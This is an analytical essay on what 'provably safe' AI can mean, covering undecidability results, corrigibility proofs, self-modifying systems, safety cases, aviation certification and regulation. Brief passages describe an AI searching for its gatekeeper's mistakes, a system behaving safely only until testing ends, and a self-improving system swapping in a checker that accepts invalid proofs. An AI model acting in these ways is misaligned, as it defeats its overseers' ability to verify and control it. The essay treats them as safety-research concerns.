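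Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that human reasoning is superior, and they note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, which only have to be accurate to within 25 percentage points. For any such system, some program provably stops at least 99 percent of the time, but the system never gives an answer about it. This tolerance for error makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of demanding perfection, but the proof still relies on programs that contain a copy of the system. A real system can decline to answer questions about such programs with almost no loss of usefulness. "Safe" here means making no false claims, which has little to do with avoiding harm, since a safe system could still give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

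### Whether safety can outlast a change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a general AI system can never have a lasting safety certificate. The central theorem is that for certain update rules, which turn any program into its next version, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

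One of the paper's two conclusions is that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow from its theorem. In the example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem covers all programs, including those whose current safety is unknown, and in this example the difficulty comes from those programs. The conclusion does hold for some other update rules, such as one that lets the current version specify any program and makes the next version fail if that program ever stops.

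Contrary to the other conclusion, a system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing. Suppose an agent's behaviour changes as it learns about new suppliers every day, but it makes all its payments through a fixed program that refuses any above $5,000. A proof by induction that no payment exceeds the limit covers every future version of the agent, as long as the agent can't alter the program.

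Gumbau Mezquita's impossibility results apply only if one verifier must handle every program and the system may change itself in any way. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that they no longer apply if developers allow only a small set of safe changes, which would somewhat limit self-improvement. The paper treats unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general, but developers need not accept this, since people are generally intelligent without being able to rewrite their brains at will.

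The paper also argues that AI supervisors cannot solve the problem, because each would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own. It claims that a weaker verifier would fail because it can examine only finitely many of the system's outputs, and there could always be a violation among the rest. This is a sound objection to testing, but it does not apply to a proof checker, which can check a finite proof about infinitely many inputs. Lean's kernel, for example, can check proofs written by systems far more capable than itself.

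### Systems built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties and guaranteeing that the systems stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops and can be checked, though this may be very slow. An agent that runs a network in a loop might never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

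If every input has L bits, a verifier can in principle run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. For 100-character messages at 8 bits per character, that is more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs. The paper's more practical suggestion is a filter that judges each output as it appears and replaces a bad one with a harmless default.

Guaranteed stopping is not enough to make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. For example, a program could take a number n, run M for n steps, and open the vault if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if M never stops. Limiting the input length makes a complete check possible, and real systems can have such a limit, since language models accept only a certain amount of text.

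Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, because somebody still has to write the function that judges the outputs.

### Provable corrigibility

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to prove a more specific property, corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI system or shut it down. The system adds up five scores, with weights a₁ to a₅ that decrease in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

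In the simplest case, the system can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a person's approval. Waiting earns +1 for deference, and the other options earn −1, so switching to waiting gains 2a₁. If the task score lies between −B and B, the other scores can fall by at most 2a₃ + a₄ + 2Ba₅ in total. Nayebi chooses the weights so that

2a₁ > 2a₃ + a₄ + 2Ba₅

Waiting is then the best choice, whatever the task. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the system maximises this sum. Training does not guarantee that, so developers would still need evidence that their system maximises it.

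Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to scores that a system has learned imperfectly. The bound on the chance of failure contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the number of rounds and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. Unless designers cap the rewards, the theorem's conditions require later rewards to count for very little. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the factor is about 1.1 billion. Unless the errors are less than about a billionth of the size of the rewards, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

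Nayebi proves, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can always tell whether a system will ever misbehave if an attacker may have altered it in any way. Nayebi then limits the check to a fixed number of steps and states that a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of misbehaviour within those steps is zero.

The test in the proof does not establish this, because it runs the system repeatedly and returns "safe" if the estimated failure rate is below one quarter. A system that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. There is probably no fast, general test for whether the chance of misbehaving is exactly zero. A system could assign random true and false values to the variables in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave only if they satisfy every clause. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so a fast test would also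 solve 3-SAT quickly.

Repeated runs can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, as test miles do for a car. But this limit covers only the steps tested, and an attacker can program the system to behave safely until the test is over.

### Gödel's completeness theorem and safe systems

The "only path" argument leaned on Omohundro's claim that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safe system has a proof of its safety.

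The theorem covers only statements that are true in every model of the axioms, meaning every structure in which the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model of the usual axioms of arithmetic, but the others also contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. "The program never opens the vault" means that the vault opens at no step number. This can be true of the ordinary numbers and false in another model, where the vault opens at one of the extra steps. No computer reaches such a step, so the program is safe, but the axioms do not prove it.

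For any fixed list of true axioms, there are programs that never open the vault but cannot be proved safe from those axioms. If the axioms could prove every safe program safe, a checker could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the vault would open or a proof of safety would turn up, so the checker would always be right, and no such checker exists. One example of an unprovably safe program searches for a contradiction in the axioms and opens the vault if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but proving that from the axioms would also prove their consistency, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Stronger axioms can prove this program safe, but the same construction then gives a new program that they cannot prove safe.

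Omohundro's claim that every safe system has a proof of safety is correct in principle for a closed machine with finite memory, because tracing a safe machine through all its states proves that it is safe. But such a proof can be far too long to write down. The lack of a known proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe, unless its designers built it so that a short proof should exist. Omohundro recommends designing systems for verification, which is good advice even if some safe systems have no proof.

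### Programs that change themselves

A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights. If the system learns as it works, someone has to prove the property again whenever the weights change.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2005, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* contrasts it with recent systems that edit their own code and raise their benchmark scores without needing such proofs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites studies in which self-improving agents became less safe over successive revisions.

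Small error rates add up over a long series of changes, just as they do over the steps of a world model. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two requirements for a gate that judges an endless series of changes. With δₙ for the chance of accepting the nth change if it is dangerous, and tₙ for the chance of accepting it if it is beneficial:

Σδₙ is finite, and Σtₙ is infinite

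The first requirement keeps the total risk bounded, and the second lets the system keep improving. If δₙ is 0.01/n², for example, the total risk over an endless series is at most about 1.6 percent. A gate that requires a valid proof has δₙ = 0 for any danger its specification covers. It also meets the second requirement if it keeps accepting a fixed share of the beneficial changes.

Another way is to keep one part of the system fixed and prove the property from that part alone. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system with a machine-checked safety core that stayed unchanged through six releases while the system's other abilities grew. The proof is about a model of the core, not the running code.

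The fixed part should include whatever checks the changes. A system that could replace its proof checker might install one that accepts invalid proofs. Using the old checker to verify the new one gives only limited assurance, because the old checker's axioms cannot prove even their own consistency.

Learned judges also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that one saved verifier in a system called SEAR was wrong about 91 percent of the later attempts it passed. The paper recommends that no component that can change should both propose a change and judge it. It also warns that undoing an update restores only the software, so limits on what a robot may try must be in place before the trial.

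## What a claim of provable safety would have to include

A safety core that stays fixed while the rest of a system changes gives engineers something to prove, but anyone who relies on the system also needs to know what the proof covers. Suppose a company advertises a "provably safe" insulin pump. A neural network chooses the doses, and a small controller program limits how much the pump can deliver. A complete claim would have these parts:

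| Part of the claim | For the pump |
|---|---|
| System and boundary | Version 4.2 of the controller, but not the neural network, the glucose sensor or the phone app |
| Property | The pump delivers at most 10 units of insulin in any hour |
| Environment | The cartridge holds insulin of standard strength, and the motor moves only as commanded |
| Adversary | Someone who can send the pump any radio message but cannot open it |
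| Time span | 30 days from each restart |
| Trusted base | The compiler, the model of the processor and the proof checker |
| Confidence | An independent assessor puts the chance of a false assumption at one in a thousand |
| Upkeep | The pharmacy checks every cartridge, and the manufacturer inspects the motor once a year |

If the company doesn't say what the proof covers, patients may think it shows that the neural network chooses the right doses. If the company gives no version number, it can replace the controller in an update and keep advertising the same claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends stating the model version, the tools, the operating conditions, the acceptable risk, and which changes require a new check.

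Without a stated property, "provably safe" could mean merely that the software never crashes, but a pump can deliver a fatal dose without crashing. Even the property in the table covers only overdoses, and some patients would die if the pump delivered nothing.

The controller counts motor steps, so the limit depends on what is in the cartridge. Some insulin is five times the standard strength, and the pump could deliver the equivalent of 50 units an hour of it even if its program worked perfectly. The guarantee also depends on what adversary is assumed. A claim that the pump "tolerates corrupted messages" may hold only if the corruption is random. A checksum, a number computed from the message, catches nearly all accidental errors, but an attacker can compute the right checksum for a forged message.

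The time span a claim can cover may depend on a clock. A counter that stores milliseconds in 32 bits returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the pump's controller then loses track of what it delivered in the past hour, it could allow a second full dose, and a claim with no time limit would be false. The claim would also have to name its trusted base. An auditor told only that the pump is "mathematically proved" safe has no reason to examine the compiler, but a compiler error could give the pump different instructions from those in the proof.

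An assumption can also be true on the day of sale and false a year later, for instance if a pharmacy changes its supplier. Nobody may notice unless someone is assigned to check. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets six conditions for relying on systems that nobody fully understands, including assigned responsibility and maintenance over time. It also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", roughly how long people keep relying on a claim after one of its assumptions has failed.

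The figure for confidence may look like a formality, but it often determines how strong the whole claim is.

### Testing for rare failures

If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Suppose it has done so. To find the 95 percent upper bound on λ, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

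After 3,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one per thousand hours, because at any higher rate a run that long without a failure would have been less than 5 percent likely. A bound of one failure per billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 34 years for ten thousand machines running at once.

The billion-hour figure comes from aviation. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains it with a fleet of 100 aircraft that together fly about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each failure must occur less than about once in a billion hours for the fleet to have a reasonable chance of avoiding them all. At exactly that rate, the fleet would average one catastrophic failure over its ten million hours.

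Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines ways to shorten the testing. One is to remove bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, this would have required removing 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to find. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs, and confirming that the versions fail independently would again take too much testing.

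This is why industries that need very low failure rates want proof. A proof gives grounds for believing that software has no fault of a certain kind, rather than estimating how often such a fault causes trouble. Software without that kind of fault will not fail in that way however long it runs. Rushby (2009) uses this idea in *Software Verification and System Assurance* to bound the chance of failure. Perfect software never fails, so the chance of a failure is no greater than the chance that the software is imperfect.

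### Doubt about the assumptions

The inequality makes the guarantee depend on how sure people are of the proof and everything it assumes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. With F for the failure and A for the event that the argument is sound:

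P(F) = P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure in a given hour to one in a billion, and there is one chance in a thousand that its assumptions are false. If nobody knows what would happen in that case, P(F | not A) could be as high as 1. The overall bound is then

P(F) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Improving the proved figure to one in a trillion would change practically nothing.

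One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure, since Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof checker removes most of the doubt about the calculations but little of the doubt about the model. Rushby similarly ranks wrongly formalised requirements and assumptions as the greatest danger for verified software, followed by gaps in what the proof covers and then errors in the proof tools.

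The bound improves if engineers know that a false assumption would rarely lead to disaster. If they put the chance that it would at one in a thousand as well, the overall risk falls to just over one in a million, as Ord and colleagues calculate. A separate argument for the same conclusion can also improve the bound, provided it doesn't share the doubtful assumption.

The bound is also less discouraging than it looks for long periods. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance that an aircraft's software survives n flights without failing as

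p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software has no serious fault, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on a given flight. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If p is 0.999, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99.9 percent, even over a billion flights. No feasible amount of testing could establish that. It holds because the software either has a fault from the start or never has one, whereas the per-step errors of a world model add up. An assumption about the surroundings can also become false later, which is why upkeep belongs in the claim.

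Regulators still want some protection in case the software is faulty. Rushby and colleagues describe how operating experience provides this protection. Early approval only has to cover a small fleet for perhaps six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports approving a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. This is a sensible way to introduce insulin pumps, but a poor one for a system whose first failure could kill millions of people.

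A simple monitor can strengthen the guarantee for a complicated system. In Rushby's example, the main system fails once in 10,000 uses, and the chance that its verified monitor is imperfect is also one in 10,000. Under suitable conditions the two figures can be multiplied, giving a combined failure rate of one in 100 million. A gatekeeper around an AI system has the same structure, but the calculation requires a failure rate for the AI. If the AI searches for the gatekeeper's mistakes, its failure rate in ordinary use can't be relied on, and the only safe bound on the combined rate is the one in 10,000 chance that the gatekeeper is imperfect.

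### Safety cases

Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that without a sound argument, claims and evidence give only the appearance of assurance. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

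*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) sketches a safety case for some small thermostat programs, with a diagram that links each goal to the smaller goals beneath it. For the thermostat proved at the beginning, the top claim might be that the heating never makes the room dangerously hot. It would need at least four supporting claims:

- The program keeps the heater off after any reading above 20 degrees. A machine-checked proof can show this.
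- The sensor reads the room's temperature correctly. This takes calibration tests, repeated as the sensor ages.
- A minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees, and the room doesn't warm up by itself. Someone has to measure this in the actual room, including on a sunny day.
- A temperature of 22 degrees is safe for the people in the room. This is a medical judgement.

Proof supports only one of the four, but it supports that one far better than testing could.

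A safety case can also be worthless. Rushby reports that an independent review reached this verdict on the safety case for a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. Engineers speak of "paper safety" when people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made.

### Formal proof in aviation

Aviation relies mainly on shared standards. Since 2011, the standard for airborne software, DO-178C, and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, have allowed formal proof to replace some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and a military transport. An engineer wrote down what each small piece of code must do, and a tool tried to prove that the code did it. This took less effort overall than testing each piece.

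Besides completing the proof, Airbus had to justify every assumption, check that the compiler preserved the proven properties, and test the assembled system on its hardware. Engineers also had to review the requirements, because no formal method can detect every missing requirement.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recognises DO-333 but says applicants cannot use it on its own. A company that modifies approved software has to analyse what the change affects and verify those parts again. Regulators approve the software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

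The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why that wider view matters. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software largely did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

### Safety cases for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think most work on AI safety cases starts too late, with a finished model that is judged safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and testing supplements those decisions. By the same reasoning, an AI safety case should cover the choice of training methods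 and continue until the developer retires the model.

They also criticise one published example in which the claim that a system "poses no risk" of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such a strong claim is hard to support anyway. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes the probability of safety in a claim from people's confidence in that claim. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent confident that a system poses no risk at all, but 99 percent confident that its risk is at most 1 percent. Multiplying their confidence by the probability of safety in each claim gives 90 percent for the stronger claim and about 98 percent for the weaker one, so the weaker claim provides more assurance.

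AI systems also change in ways that older methods did not have to handle. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that a supplier may update a model in ways its customers don't control. If a hospital builds a safety case around a supplier's model, an update can suddenly make the case out of date. Lee and colleagues therefore propose reusable templates and a safety case that developers update as new test results and monitoring data arrive.

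Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system, because an AI model can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands. They propose that anyone who approves a system should also have to show that they can explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if something changed, and say what they don't understand. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but have not yet given the tests to any decision-maker. They also found that AI developers do not supply customers with safety cases for their models, so a company like this one would have to argue for the safety of a component it cannot examine.

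This problem is worse for safety cases than for proofs. Lean can check a proof that no person has read, but no program can check whether a sensor is accurate enough or whether a list of dangers is complete.

### Four meanings of "provably safe"

People use the phrase for claims that differ greatly in strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A component meets its specification | A checked proof, a review of the specification, and an examination of the trusted base |
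| An agent stays within its permitted actions | The same for the monitor, plus evidence that every action passes through it and that the agent cannot alter it |
| Outcomes are safe relative to a model | A definition of harm, a world model, a proved bound, and measurements that show how well the model fits |
| The system is safe without conditions | No evidence would be enough |

The seL4 kernel and the Airbus code have the evidence for the first claim. Most current designs have good informal arguments and test results for the second, and a full proof of a small monitor looks feasible. The third is realistic where engineers can model the surroundings, as with cars that keep a safe distance, but nobody has come close to establishing it for a general-purpose assistant.

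The last claim fails because every proof about a machine has premises about the machine and its surroundings. Tegmark appears to want something close to that claim. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that the harm is "impossible according to the laws of physics", not in the weak sense of persuading a judge. But someone still has to inspect the actual machine and persuade others of the result, so a proof about the machine always depends partly on persuasion.

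A misleading advertisement usually gives evidence for one claim and lets readers infer a stronger one. If a pump's maker has proved that its controller meets a specification, the honest wording is "the controller limits the dose to 10 units an hour", followed by the conditions under which the proof holds.

### What the law would have to do

Proofs leave three jobs for policy. Somebody has to require them, audit their assumptions and decide who pays when an assumption fails.

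Companies have little reason to publish a safety claim with all its conditions if a competitor can call its system "provably safe" without stating any. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to show that a system is safe once it passes some threshold of risk or capability. Society could set the standard with a risk curve, which limits how many events of each size may happen per year. For example, the curve might allow accidents that kill one person to happen a thousand times as often as accidents that kill a thousand.

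An auditor should spend most of their time on the assumptions, since a program can check the proof. Rushby recommends testing a formal specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should be false do fail. For the pump, an auditor could also load the wrong insulin and see whether anything stops it. The auditor should not depend on the company for future work, because then the system is likely to be safe only on paper.

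Liability is easier to assign when the claim lists who maintains each assumption. If the controller delivers 12 units in an hour while all the stated conditions hold, the manufacturer should be liable. If the pharmacy supplied insulin of the wrong strength, the pharmacy should be liable, though a court might also ask why the manufacturer let the cartridge fit. Dykstra notes that an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone.

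In the same talk, Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for how many people will suffer side effects.

The comparison with drugs supports putting the burden of proof on the seller, but it gives weaker support for a numerical rule. Drug companies get their figures by giving the drug to volunteers and counting the side effects. Nobody can count catastrophes caused by general AI, so the risk estimate would have to come from a model, and the chance that the model is wrong could easily exceed the risk it estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes this objection to risk estimates for particle colliders, where the chance that the estimate is wrong is much greater than the chance of disaster it gives. A developer could also choose assumptions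 that produce whatever number the law required.

US and European aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion appears only in the accompanying guidance, which Rushby quotes, as an aid to engineering judgement. Regulators keep the number out of the rule even though they understand aircraft very well, which is a good reason to hesitate before putting one into law for AI systems that nobody understands nearly as well.

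Supporters of the proposal have a strong reply. If a developer cannot give any credible bound on the chance that its system kills millions of people, that is a reason not to allow the system. The law could also require the developer to publish its assumptions and have an independent body estimate the chance that they are false. Including that chance in the total risk would stop a developer from satisfying the law with a tiny number from a doubtful model.

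With that addition, the proposal would be workable for a grid controller or an insulin pump. For general AI it would amount to a ban for now, because nobody has a definition of harm or a world model good enough to support the number. Tegmark might well welcome a ban, but legislators should then debate the proposal as one, including how long it should last and how they would enforce it abroad.
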